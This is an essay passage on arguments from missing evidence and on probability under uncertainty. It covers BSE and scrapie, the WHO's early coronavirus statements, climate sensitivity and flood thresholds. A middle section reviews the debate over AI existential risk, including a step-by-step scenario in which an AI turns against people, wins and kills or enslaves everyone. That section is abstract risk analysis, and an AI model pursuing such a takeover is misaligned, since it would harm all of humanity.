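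The conclusion that BSE could not infect people was false. Variant CJD has killed 178 people in the United Kingdom, and Santé publique France, the French public health agency, counts another 28 deaths in France. Many scientists had feared much higher numbers. In 2000, one team of modellers could not rule out 136,000 British cases. The known British toll is about one death per 300,000 people, so the committee's word "minute" was arguably accurate for the average person who ate beef. But the committee had no way to know this in 1990, and the bans on infectious tissue probably kept the number down.

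### Whether the scrapie finding was proof

Cummings thinks the 1987 argument about scrapie was sound even though the analogy to BSE failed. In her view, the French study had run long enough to make the record complete, and the literature review made the search exhaustive, so the absence of evidence "did indeed constitute proof" that scrapie does not infect people. *Public health reasoning* (Cummings, 2013) also uses the scrapie argument as its main example of a strong argument from ignorance.

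The argument has considerable merit. People had been eating sheep with scrapie for centuries, long enough for even a very slow disease to appear, whereas BSE was too new for that. CJD was no more common in countries with scrapie than in Australia and New Zealand, which had almost no scrapie. Researchers had also looked for clusters of CJD in places where scrapie was common and found none.

The weakness is that doctors might not have recognised a human case. Variant CJD attracted attention because it killed young people and did unusual damage to their brains. Ordinary CJD appears without any known cause in roughly one person per million each year, most often in old age. If scrapie takes decades to develop in people who eat infected sheep, it would also kill them in old age, and it might look like ordinary CJD.

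Suppose, for illustration, that scrapie caused one in twenty cases of CJD in the countries that had it. In Britain this would be two or three deaths a year. Australia and New Zealand together had about 20 million people in 1987, so at the ordinary rate they would have had about 300 cases in fifteen years. Without scrapie they would have had about 285. A total of that size typically varies by about 17 cases in either direction by chance, so nobody could have noticed the missing 15. The comparison was good evidence that scrapie does not cause most CJD, but weak evidence that it never causes any.

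A long experiment on monkeys has since made this more than a theoretical worry. In *Transmission of scrapie prions to primate after an extended silent incubation period*, Comoy, Mikol and colleagues (2015) injected prions from several animal diseases into the brains of macaques. They included scrapie as a control, expecting it to have no effect. After more than nine years, the macaque that had received scrapie became anxious, stiff and unsteady, and its brain had the characteristic holes. Paul Brown, who had led the 1987 study, was a co-author.

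Comoy and colleagues thought it unlikely that the animal had developed the disease spontaneously, because it was 14, about 40% of the way through a macaque's normal life, and nobody had ever seen a spontaneous case in a laboratory primate. They also thought contamination unlikely, because the damage did not match any of the other prion diseases they had studied in macaques. Some earlier researchers had stopped watching their monkeys after seven to nine years, so they might have missed a case like this one.

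This is still only one monkey, which received a large dose directly into its brain, and Comoy and colleagues say the result should be treated as a case report. In *Atypical Scrapie Prions from Sheep and Lack of Disease in Transgenic Mice*, Wadsworth and colleagues (2013) injected sheep prions into mice engineered to make the human prion protein, and the mice did not develop disease. The experiment had a good positive control, because mice of the same kind do fall ill when given BSE or human CJD. But laboratory mice live for only about two years, which may be too short for a disease that takes ten years to develop in a macaque. Another group first passed scrapie prions through other mice and then infected engineered mice with them, though only a few fell ill.

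The 2020 paper *Prion infection, transmission, and cytopathology modeled in a low-biohazard human cell line* still described whether sheep prions can infect people as controversial. It seems likely that eating scrapie-infected meat is either harmless or very rarely harmful. The 1987 evidence was good support for that conclusion, but "proof" is too strong a word for it.

*Afterthoughts about bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* (Brown, 2001) gives a better argument from missing evidence, about whether American cattle had BSE. Inspectors had examined the brains of more than 12,000 cattle that could not stand or seemed to have a brain disease, and had found no cases. Critics objected that hardly any healthy cattle had been tested. Brown replied that someone who wanted to know whether a country had Alzheimer's disease would examine old people first.

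He could also use Swiss results to estimate how many cases the search would have found. Swiss inspectors had tested 40,000 cattle and found about one case per thousand. Half of the cases were among the 15,000 animals that could not stand, a rate of roughly one in 750 for this high-risk group. At that rate, the American inspectors should have found about 16 cases. Most of the American tests used only a microscope, but even the 3,000 or so animals that also had a test for the prion protein should have included about four cases, and the chance of finding none would have been about 2%.

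Brown concluded that the United States did not have BSE at the Swiss level. He accepted that it might have something much rarer, such as spontaneous disease in one cow per million. Officials found a case in a cow from Canada in December 2003 and confirmed the first case in an American-born cow in 2005. These cases would refute someone who had said in 2001 that American cattle were free of BSE, but they don't refute Brown's comparison with Switzerland.

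### Whether the public can tell the difference

Cummings studied whether ordinary people can tell when to trust a no-evidence statement. She collected anonymous postal questionnaires from 879 people aged 18 to 65. About two-thirds were women, and about two-thirds had been to university. They read short accounts of public health problems and answered two comprehension questions after each, which disguised the purpose of the study. They then said whether they accepted a conclusion, such as that a drug was safe, and why.

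Eight of the accounts involved an ignorance argument. Cummings varied whether the record was closed and whether the search was exhaustive, and she wrote one real and one invented account for each of the four combinations. In the invented account of an asthma drug, for example, researchers had tested the drug on several thousand people in several countries, and an independent committee had reviewed all the results. In the account of a food additive, plenty of research existed, but the scientist who vouched for the additive had read little of it.

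The percentages of people who accepted the conclusion were:

| Record and search | Invented case | Accepted | Real case | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed record, exhaustive search | Asthma drug | 68.4% | Scrapie | 71.4% |
| Closed record, limited search | Food additive | 33% | Genetically modified food | 17.6% |
| Open record, exhaustive search | Food poisoning | 16.6% | Swine flu vaccine | 25.3% |
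| Open record, limited search | Factory waste | 10.3% | BSE | 20% |

Cummings presents the figures of 68.4%, 33%, 16.6% and 10.3% as her general result, but they appear to come only from the invented cases. The figures for the invented and real cases both support her main finding, that people are much more willing to accept the conclusion when both conditions hold. The order of the other combinations differs between the two sets. In the real cases, fewer people accepted that genetically modified food was safe than accepted that BSE could not infect humans, although by the time of the survey BSE had killed many people.

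Each combination had only one real and one invented account, so it is hard to separate the effect of the conditions from the effect of the subject. Many people in Britain, for example, distrusted genetically modified food before they saw the questionnaire. Some of the written explanations are more persuasive than the percentages. One man of 50, whose education ended with secondary school, doubted the early statements about BSE because asbestosis can appear 30 years after someone breathes in asbestos.

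Cummings was struck by how sharply acceptance fell when only one condition failed. She attributes the fall to people's known difficulty with double negatives such as "no evidence that the vaccine is unsafe". This cannot be the whole explanation, because most people accepted the statement about the asthma drug, which contained the same double negative. The fall may also not have been a mistake. The probability of detecting harm is the product of two chances, so it is low if either chance is low, and people who rejected the conclusion whenever either condition failed were reasoning quite well.

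The participants had an advantage that the public usually lacks, since each account described the search, and official announcements often don't.

### The new coronavirus in January 2020

On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of pneumonia cases, which scientists soon traced to a new coronavirus. On 14 January, the World Health Organization posted on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence of human-to-human transmission". At a press briefing the same day, one of its experts, Maria Van Kerkhove, called limited human-to-human transmission "certainly possible". The organization had not said that the virus did not spread between people, though critics later accused it of doing so. But far more people saw the post, which did not mention that such transmission was possible, than heard the briefing.

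The investigations were unlikely to have settled the question by then. They were two weeks old, and China had confirmed only 41 cases. Investigators had concentrated on people with links to a seafood market, so they were likely to miss anyone who had caught the virus from another person elsewhere in the city. Doctors also had reason to keep quiet, because the Wuhan police had reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues.

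There was also good reason, before anyone looked, to expect the virus to spread between people. SARS and MERS, the two dangerous coronaviruses that had emerged since 2002, both did. Suppose someone therefore started with a 50% probability that the new virus was spreading this way, and thought investigators had a 30% chance of finding clear evidence by mid-January if it was. Their failure to find any would lower the probability only to about 41%.

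The word "clear" also mattered, because there was already some evidence that the virus spread between people. On 15 January, Wuhan's health commission described a married couple who had both caught it. The husband, who worked at the market, fell ill first, and his wife said she had not been there. Five days later the physician Zhong Nanshan confirmed on Chinese television that the virus was passing between people, and said one patient had infected 14 health workers. At the end of the month, Qun Li and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the virus had been spreading among close contacts since the middle of December.

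## What probability follows from not knowing

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far evidence should shift a probability, but it doesn't provide the starting probability, or prior. People could base their prior for the new coronavirus on SARS and MERS, but some risks have no close precedent. A person who says "no one knows" about such a risk seems to have declined to choose a prior, yet many people who say it go on to treat the danger as unlikely. Two prominent bloggers argued about this in 2023.

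### Cowen's case

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Tyler Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The Free Press soon republished it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). Existential risk here means the risk that AI will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

Cowen thinks that hardly any living American has experienced truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to bring some. He argues that nobody can predict the longer-term effects of such changes. His example is the printing press, which made the scientific revolution possible but also helped cause Europe's wars of religion and later spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. No one who saw the first presses really foresaw these effects, and Cowen would still choose to have the press "in a heartbeat".

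Cowen also distrusts the way people become alarmed. It is easier to destroy than to create, and it is easier to imagine the world ending with a "boom" than to list in advance all the ways a society might adjust to a new technology. He therefore expects people who reason about the future from a blank slate to grow more pessimistic the longer they go on, and to mistake their long arguments for foresight.

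He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He considered existential risk from AI "a distant possibility", like every other future a person might imagine. He did not think everyone should ignore it, and had paid for some AI safety research himself.

Cowen expected readers to ask whether they should board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. He answered that they can't stay on the ground, because the long period of calm is ending anyway. In his view, people face an unpredictable future with or without AI, but with AI they at least get something in return, and it might help with other existential risks. This is probably his best argument, because it doesn't depend on extinction by AI being improbable. However, it assumes that a world that slows AI down would be about as dangerous as one that doesn't, and someone who can't foresee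 either world can't compare them.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander responded within days on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summarised Cowen as saying that we have no idea how AI will go, and therefore it will be fine. Alexander himself thought it would probably be fine, since he put the chance of extinction at 33%, but he objected to the reasoning. He said he had trouble finding a strong version of it, and considered whether Cowen meant that extinction has a low base rate, that it is only one possibility among many, or that people must give an unproven danger a probability of zero. He did not discuss the argument that there is no calm to preserve.

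The easiest idea to reject is that an unproven claim has zero probability. Alexander recalls doctors who dismissed worries about the coronavirus because no study had shown that it spread between people. When asked for evidence that it didn't spread, the doctors replied that this was the null hypothesis and needed none. But a null hypothesis is the claim that a statistician sets out to test, and it may be very improbable. Alexander says people have to make their best guess when nobody can prove a claim either way. He would guess that an untested drug does not cure cancer, because most things don't.

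Cowen never said the probability was zero, though, and "distant possibility" was vague enough to cover almost any other number. Alexander asked whether it meant 33%, or 5 to 10%, or 1%. He suspected that the phrase let Cowen tell readers not to worry about the danger without being accused of dismissing it. The criticism is fair, because a one-in-ten chance of extinction and a one-in-ten-million chance might both seem distant but call for very different levels of concern.

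### One outcome among many

Alexander tests the idea that extinction is only one possibility among many by imagining that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium. They might be long dead, or they might kill everyone. If someone lists a hundred such possibilities and divides the probability equally among them, the chance that the aliens kill everyone is 1%. Someone who thought of two hundred would get 0.5%. Alexander objects that we have no reason to think the possibilities are equally specific or equally likely.

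The 1% comes from the *principle of indifference*, which gives several possibilities the same probability if you have no reason to favour any of them. It works for a die, because the six faces are physically alike and everybody would list the same six. But it gives different answers when people divide up the possibilities differently. The list of alien visits, for example, could just as well have separate entries for killing everyone with heat, with disease or by pushing the Earth out of its orbit.

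The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known illustration in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989). A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and nobody outside knows anything else about them. If every side length from 0 to 2 centimetres is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 centimetre is 1/2. But a cube with a side of 1 centimetre has a face area of 1 square centimetre, so if every area from 0 to 4 is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Its volume is 1 cubic centimetre, so if every volume from 0 to 8 is equally likely, the probability is 1/8.

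All three calculations are about the same cubes, and ignorance gives no reason to prefer length to volume. The obvious fix is a rule that gives the same answer for both. One such rule treats every halving of the side as equally likely, so a side between 1 and 2 is as probable as one between 0.5 and 1. It works for volume too, since halving the side always divides the volume by eight. But a length can be halved forever, and 100% cannot be divided equally among infinitely many halvings. The rule therefore needs a smallest cube, and choosing one requires some knowledge of the factory. If the smallest has a side of 0.1, the probability of a side of at most 1 is about 77%, and if the smallest has a side of 0.001, it is about 91%.

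Cowen is right that all specific scenarios are unlikely, but extinction could still be likely because it covers every way in which AI might kill everyone. Similarly, any exact temperature at noon tomorrow, to a thousandth of a degree, is unlikely, but the temperature may be almost certain to be above freezing.

The cube factory is also a problem for Alexander. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. Suppose a person who knows nothing about AI follows this rule and gives 50% to both "AI will cause human extinction by 2050" and "AI will cause human extinction by 2100". These numbers imply no chance of extinction by AI between 2050 and 2100. But the person knows nothing about those years either, so by the same rule they should also give 50% to extinction in that period.

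Alexander did not get his 33% from this rule, and he used the 50% mainly to say that anyone who gives a different number must have a specific reason. The better conclusion is that any number, including 50%, needs a reason.

### Which past cases to count

People usually look for a reason in the record of similar cases, which statisticians call a *reference class*. Alexander imagines an opponent who says that people have made a hundred major inventions since they took up farming, none of which killed humanity, so the base rate is about 0%. He replies that a more intelligent species has succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times, starting with the australopithecines, and wiped it out each time, so the base rate is about 100%. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis".

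Both sides of the exchange are weaker than they sound. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived in East Africa at the same time for about half a million years, so it is far from clear that one exterminated the other. By the rule of three, a hundred harmless inventions are still compatible with a risk of up to about 3% per invention. An older formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of disaster on the next trial after *n* safe ones as 1 ÷ (n + 2), or about 1% here. But Laplace assumed that every possible rate of disaster was equally likely beforehand, so the formula again relies on the principle of indifference.

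Someone could use both classes and weight them by how much AI resembles each. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if AI is like an ordinary invention and 90% if it is like a more intelligent species. A person who is 95% sure it is like an ordinary invention should then put the risk at about 4.6%. If they are only 80% sure, they should put it at about 18%. The estimate depends almost entirely on how closely AI resembles a new species, which we can't determine by counting past cases.

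A popular version of the argument from past inventions lists old fears that now look silly. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen invoked the myth of Prometheus and the fear of fire. In a public debate the same month, the AI researcher Yann LeCun pointed out that the Catholic Church had opposed the printing press and that people had once thought train passengers would be unable to breathe. The objection is that the list includes only technologies that people kept because they turned out well. This is survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that survived. The list leaves out passenger airships. It also leaves out leaded petrol, which the physician Alice Hamilton correctly warned in 1925 would poison the public. Without such cases, the list can't show how often fears about new technologies turn out to be wrong.

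A commenter discussing Langosco's *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023) made the argument in a form that avoids this mistake. He counted everything people have developed for economic benefit, including leaded petrol, and said nearly all of it has been fairly good to very good. He also argued that the pattern should continue because AI companies will make more money if their products are safe.

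That is evidence that AI will probably be useful. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because a technology can benefit its customers in most years and still have a small chance of causing a catastrophe. Anyone who uses the record to argue against precautions is also relying on a success rate that precautions helped produce. Early steam boilers, for example, often exploded, and they became safer after engineers wrote standards and inspectors enforced them.

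Lauro Langosco, an AI safety researcher, thinks disputes of this kind are mostly about what happens by default. Airliners rarely crash, and when one does, several things have often gone wrong at once. Uncertainty about an airliner is reassuring, since any particular story about a crash is probably wrong. New software usually fails the first time someone runs it, and after the programmer fixes one bug, another can still crash it, so uncertainty about it should not reassure anyone. A company should likewise worry more if its security engineers do not understand its computer system.

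The distinction is useful, but applying it requires deciding whether AI is more like an airliner or a new program. Langosco suggests that AI is more like the new program, because people would be building it for the first time and it might work against them. He leaves the full argument to other writers.

### Long arguments

Alexander's reply also doesn't address Cowen's suspicion of long arguments, which has some mathematical support. If an argument has nine steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier steps are true, the chance that all nine are true is about 13%.

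The commenter titotal put a similar point to Langosco. For AI to destroy humanity, people must build a highly capable system, it must turn against them, it must win, and it must then kill or enslave everyone. Anyone who thinks this is 90% likely must be about 97% sure of each step on average. Langosco first objected that the steps are not independent, but agreed that multiplying the probabilities was fine once titotal explained that each one was conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

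This is a good reason to doubt very confident predictions of doom, but it does not make the danger negligible. Giving each of the four steps a 70% chance results in a total probability of 24%, and giving each a 50% chance results in about 6%. Getting below 1% requires an average of less than about 32% per step, which takes evidence against the steps. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied his probabilities for six steps leading to an existential catastrophe by 2070: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. The result was about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

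The product is also the chance of disaster by only one route, and other routes would add to the total risk. A critic can make the product look tiny by dividing the story into more steps without raising the probability of each step to match. A safe outcome can be broken into steps as well. Researchers must learn to control the systems, companies must use what they learn, and governments must deal with the companies that don't.

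Cowen also suspected that people who think about AI for a long time become alarmed whether or not there is any danger. Suppose that 60% of them would become alarmed if the danger were real and 50% would if it were not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, so their alarm is almost no evidence of danger. Cowen offered no data on how people's opinions change, but his suspicion seems reasonable for small groups who mostly read one another. If he is right, an outsider should largely ignore the alarm and go back to their prior, but that gives them no reason to set the prior low.

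### What Cowen has said since

In April 2023 Cowen asked for the leading refereed paper that used a formal model to show that the risk from AGI was high. He asked GPT-4 and people who ought to know, and found none (Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023)). He invited young readers to consider what they would infer if any other field lacked such papers, but added that this didn't mean the claims about AGI risk were wrong.

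This argument is better than the one from unpredictability because it gives a reason to expect the evidence to exist. Cowen says that people who believe the whole world is at stake should be obsessed with convincing everyone else, including scientists. How much the absence of such a paper counts against the danger depends on how likely one would have been by 2023 if the danger were real. The field was small then, and many of its members preferred blogs to journals. *Where's the foom?*, written by someone who had been searching for similar work, lists three papers that people offered in reply. One was Carlsmith's, which has explicit steps and numbers, but the numbers are his own judgements, so a referee could have checked his reasoning but not whether an estimate such as 40% was right.

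Cowen's doubts are not about how capable AI will become. In April 2025 he wrote that he considered OpenAI's o3 to be AGI. In March 2026 he argued in The Free Press against government brakes on AI, saying that America's enemies would not apply them. That summer, Cowen answered "Not much" when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen asks why people who fear AI do not bet on it. He suggests that they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that would pay them if prices fell below a set level in a crash, and keep the rest of their money invested as usual. Most of the bad scenarios, he says, include a period of panic in which they could collect before everyone dies. He suspects that they don't buy puts because, deep down, they think it "really won't be that bad after all".

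The journalist Matthew Yglesias replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that people worried about AI safety mostly expect AI to transform the economy first. He says their investment advice to him has been bullish, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and admits that sounding so much like the optimists is a little embarrassing for them. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* adds that there is little point in buying protection against extinction, because the sellers would not survive to pay out.

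Cowen's period of panic partly answers that last objection, but a sincere worrier might still find puts a bad buy. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone over the next thirty years, and that a crash would come first in a third of those cases. The chance of such a crash is then about 0.1% a year, so the puts would have to pay around 900 times their price for that chance alone to justify buying them. Cowen's suggestion also relies on a prediction that the disaster would come slowly enough for investors to notice, though in 2023 he had said that no one could foresee those futures. Even if he is right that the worriers do not believe what they say, that is only indirect evidence about AI.

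### A range is not a low number

If ignorance doesn't determine a single probability, perhaps people shouldn't give one. Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, but nobody knows the mix in the other. The economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour they have to back. Saying "50%" for both urns hides the difference in what is known about them. Some philosophers and statisticians therefore use an *imprecise probability*, a range such as 30% to 70%, when the evidence doesn't support anything more exact.

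A person can learn from evidence without choosing a single prior, by holding a set of probabilities and applying Bayes' rule to each. Suppose someone puts the probability of a danger between 1% and 50%, then sees a reassuring test result with a likelihood ratio of 0.1. The 1% falls to about 0.1% and the 50% to about 9%.

This fails if the range starts out covering everything between 0% and 100%. Whatever the test shows, some priors are close enough to each end of the range to stay there, so it never narrows. Evidence could therefore never alarm or reassure people who sincerely believe that nothing can be known about a danger. Hardly anyone who says "no one knows" means this, since most would change their minds if something went badly wrong.

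A person who thinks the risk is somewhere between 1% and 30% thinks it might be as high as 30%. Settling on 1% needs as much justification as settling on a higher number, but people who hear a wide range sometimes treat it as weak support for the danger and fall back on the lowest number. Taking the middle doesn't solve the problem, because the midpoint depends on the scale. It is 15.5% on an ordinary scale and about 5.5% on a logarithmic one, and choosing between them is the cube factory problem again. How to act on a range is a separate question, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong in each direction.

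Published estimates of the risk from AI cover a range at least this wide. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey in which a quarter of researchers gave extinction or extreme disempowerment a chance of 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave extinction by the end of the century a 0.38% chance. Another group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. The events and dates differ, which explains some of the gap but surely not all.

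The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the newspaper quotes, writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", but she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. She may be right about the superforecasters, but then we are not completely clueless, and she needs a reason to prefer their number to the others.

Even one person's estimate can cover a range. Alexander's had fallen from 33% to 20% by the time he wrote *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He says the chance of an international pause might seem to lower it to 12%, but gives several reasons for keeping it at 20%. One is that critics get angry at numbers like 18%, so he rounds. He admits that he may be too attached to a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low. A range of 10% to 35% would be more accurate, but less likely to be quoted.

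### Estimates that nobody can check

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not use such numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways of estimating a risk and argue that each fails for AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an inductive estimate and say that nobody can make a good one for extinction by AI because nothing in the past is similar enough. The forecaster has to choose a reference class by intuition.

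A deductive estimate starts from a theory. No asteroid has ever wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate the risk by counting the asteroids of each size, calculating their orbits and working out what an impact would do. The risk from AI depends on inventions nobody has made and on how companies and governments will behave, and there is no comparable theory of either. Some researchers have tried to calculate how much computing power AGI would need by assuming it would need as much as a human brain, but they have to guess how much a brain uses. Even if they guessed correctly, they would not know whether people could control AGI.

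This leaves subjective estimates, in which forecasters report their judgement. Some people are measurably good at forecasting elections or wars, because others can compare hundreds of their forecasts with what happened. The psychologist Steven Pinker notes that Alexander's estimates make extinction by AI more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028 (Pinker 2026, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*). But for the nomination, unlike extinction by AI, forecasters have many past cases to learn from and will soon find out the result.

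A forecaster's good record also reveals very little about the accuracy of their small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster always says 1% for events that really have a 0.1% chance. Out of 100 such events, there is about a 90% chance that none happens, but that chance would still be about 37% if the forecaster were right. The tenfold exaggeration would therefore be hard to detect. It would also hardly affect the forecaster's reputation. A common scoring rule penalizes forecasters by the square of the gap between forecast and outcome. Under this rule, saying 52% for a fair coin adds about five times as much to the average penalty as saying 1% instead of 0.1%.

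Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who are already worried are more likely to study the subject. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible, an approach they developed further in "AI as Normal Technology".

Most of their criticisms seem right, and should make people much less confident in any particular figure. But the criticisms apply to low figures as well as high ones. A scoring rule that barely penalizes someone for saying 1% instead of 0.1% also barely penalizes saying 0.1% instead of 1%. A doctor who discovers that a thermometer is broken should stop relying on its reading of 40 degrees, but should not conclude that the patient is well. Similarly, an official who rejects an estimate of 10% as unreliable has not learned that the risk is small,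 and has no grounds for acting as though it were.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that the risk is small, but their recommendation has a problem. If a government adopts only policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, it will reject every measure whose only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe. It will make the same choices as a government that is sure the risk is negligible. A policy suited to the whole range of estimates would also have to be tolerable if the high ones were correct. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that drastic measures also do damage, and that a government should have better grounds than a guess before it restricts what people do. That is a serious argument, but it is about the harm done by acting and who must justify it.

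Others have taken the same uncertainty as a reason to find out more. In 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he accepted because he did not know how worried to be, and because the stakes were so high that he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the risk.

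## How uncertainty changes the case for acting

A person who cannot say how probable a harm is may still know enough to decide whether to guard against it. Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for £1 million, and a flood would otherwise do £100 million of damage. If the barrier would stop any flood, and *p* is the probability that one comes, building it saves an expected *p* × £100 million. That is more than the barrier costs whenever *p* is above 1%. More generally, if a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss of L, expected value favours it when:

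p > C ÷ L

The council only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1%. An engineer who says a flood is unlikely hasn't told them that, since 5% and 0.5% are both unlikely. Saying that nobody has proved a flood will come doesn't help either, because that would be true at both probabilities.

The threshold doubles to 2% if the barrier would stop only half of floods. Under the rule, losing £100 million is exactly a hundred times as bad as losing £1 million. If a flood would bankrupt the town, the loss could be worse than that, and the council could reasonably build at a probability below 1%, just as people insure their houses even though insurers collect more than they pay out.

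A very uncertain probability can still settle the decision. If a £1 million barrier would prevent £100 million of flood damage, it is worth building when the chance of a flood is above 1%. Hydrologists might put that chance anywhere between 2% and 30%, but every figure in the range favours building. The decision is harder when the range includes figures on both sides of 1%, such as 0.1% to 5%. The expected loss is then between £100,000 and £5 million, so the barrier may or may not be worth its cost.

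The council could assume the worst figure in the range, 5%, and build. But this rule ignores the rest of the range, so the council would build even if nearly every estimate were close to zero. Another rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose worst mistake would lose less money. If the council builds and the true figure is 0.1%, it has spent £900,000 more than the protection was worth. If it doesn't build and the true figure is 5%, it has given up a net £4 million. So the council would build under this rule. With a range of 0.1% to 1.5%, the worst mistake would lose £900,000 if the council built and £500,000 if it didn't, so it would not build under minimax regret but still would under the worst-case rule.

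Theorists disagree about which rule is best, but the council would still need a reason to settle on the lowest figure in the range.

### Harm that grows faster than its cause

So far we have assumed that the size of the loss is known. When it is uncertain too, more uncertainty can increase the expected harm, even if the best estimate stays the same.

Politicians have often cited uncertainty about the climate as a reason to put off cutting emissions. Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, argue that it is a reason to worry more. They studied *climate sensitivity*, the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level. Their argument depends on the harm being *convex*, which means that each extra degree does more damage than the one before. They give a formula that the economist William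 Nordhaus has used, in which T is the warming in degrees Celsius and the damage is a fraction of the world's output:

damage = −0.0045T + 0.0035T²

If warming is certain to be 3 °C, the damage is 1.8% of output. If it is equally likely to be 1 °C or 5 °C, the average is still 3 °C, but the expected damage rises to 3.2%, because the formula gives a gain of 0.1% at 1 °C and a loss of 6.5% at 5 °C. Compared with the damage at 3 °C, the loss at 5 °C is 4.7 percentage points worse, while the result at 1 °C is only 1.9 points better. The general result is called Jensen's inequality: when harm is convex, the average harm is greater than the harm at the average.

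Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated this with a distribution that cannot fall below zero but has a long upper tail. They kept the mean sensitivity at 3 °C and increased the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The last column below shows the result of the damage formula for each case, calculated using the rule that the mean of T² is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation.

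| Standard deviation | Chance above 5 °C | Chance above 7 °C | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 0.06% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 1.0 °C | 4.4% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 1.5 °C | 10.1% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 2.5 °C | 14.5% | 6.8% | 4.0% |

Greater uncertainty also makes mild warming more likely. The chance that sensitivity is below 2 °C is 42.5% with the widest spread and 0.9% with the narrowest. Yet the expected damage doubles, and about three-quarters of it comes from the one-in-seven chance of a sensitivity above 5 °C. Someone who looked only at the most likely outcomes would wrongly think the outlook had improved.

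Sea walls are a more practical example. If the sea is likely to rise by half a metre, but could rise by more or less, the walls have to rise by more than half a metre to keep the risk of flooding constant. Suppose that each 10 cm of sea level rise doubles the number of floods. If the sea ends up 20 cm higher than expected, there will be four times as many floods, and if it ends up 20 cm lower, there will be a quarter as many. When both are equally likely, the average is just over twice as many, and engineers would have to add about another 11 cm of wall to make up for it. Lewandowsky and colleagues calculate that with a standard deviation of 36 cm, which was a realistic figure when they wrote, the walls would have to rise by about a metre.

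They also object to the idea that a society that keeps emitting is doing nothing. It is adding carbon dioxide to the air, and people should compare the consequences with those of cutting emissions. The threshold rule already includes this comparison, because it sets the expected loss without the barrier against the cost of building it.

### What the result depends on

When Lewandowsky and colleagues wrote, scientists thought climate sensitivity was likely to be between 2 and 4.5 °C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, with a best estimate of 3 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. These ranges imply a standard deviation of a little under 1 °C, so the second row of the table is the closest to current knowledge. In that row, uncertainty adds less than a fifth to the damage that would follow if 3 °C were certain. So by this formula,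 most of the case for cutting emissions comes from the best estimate. Uncertainty would add more if damage at high temperatures rose faster than the formula assumes.

The result also requires the mean to stay the same, and new evidence often changes the mean as well as the spread. If scientists revised their estimate from a mean of 3 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C to a mean of 2.5 °C and a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, they would be much less certain, but the expected damage would stay at about 1.9%.

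Some harms are not convex. Suppose a factory's waste kills a lake's fish in proportion to the amount released, until at 10 tonnes they are all dead. If the factory is certain to release 10 tonnes, it will kill every fish. If it is equally likely to release 5 or 15 tonnes, it will kill three-quarters of them on average, because 15 tonnes kills no more fish than 10. The average release is the same in both cases, but uncertainty makes the expected harm smaller.

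Lewandowsky and colleagues less convincingly extend their argument to disagreement among experts. They show that if the experts' average probability of passing some temperature stays fixed, wider disagreement makes it more likely that the true probability is high. But it also makes it more likely that the true probability is low. If half the experts say 10% and half say 30%, and there is no reason to trust either half more, the chance of passing that temperature is 20%, just as it would be if they all said 20%.

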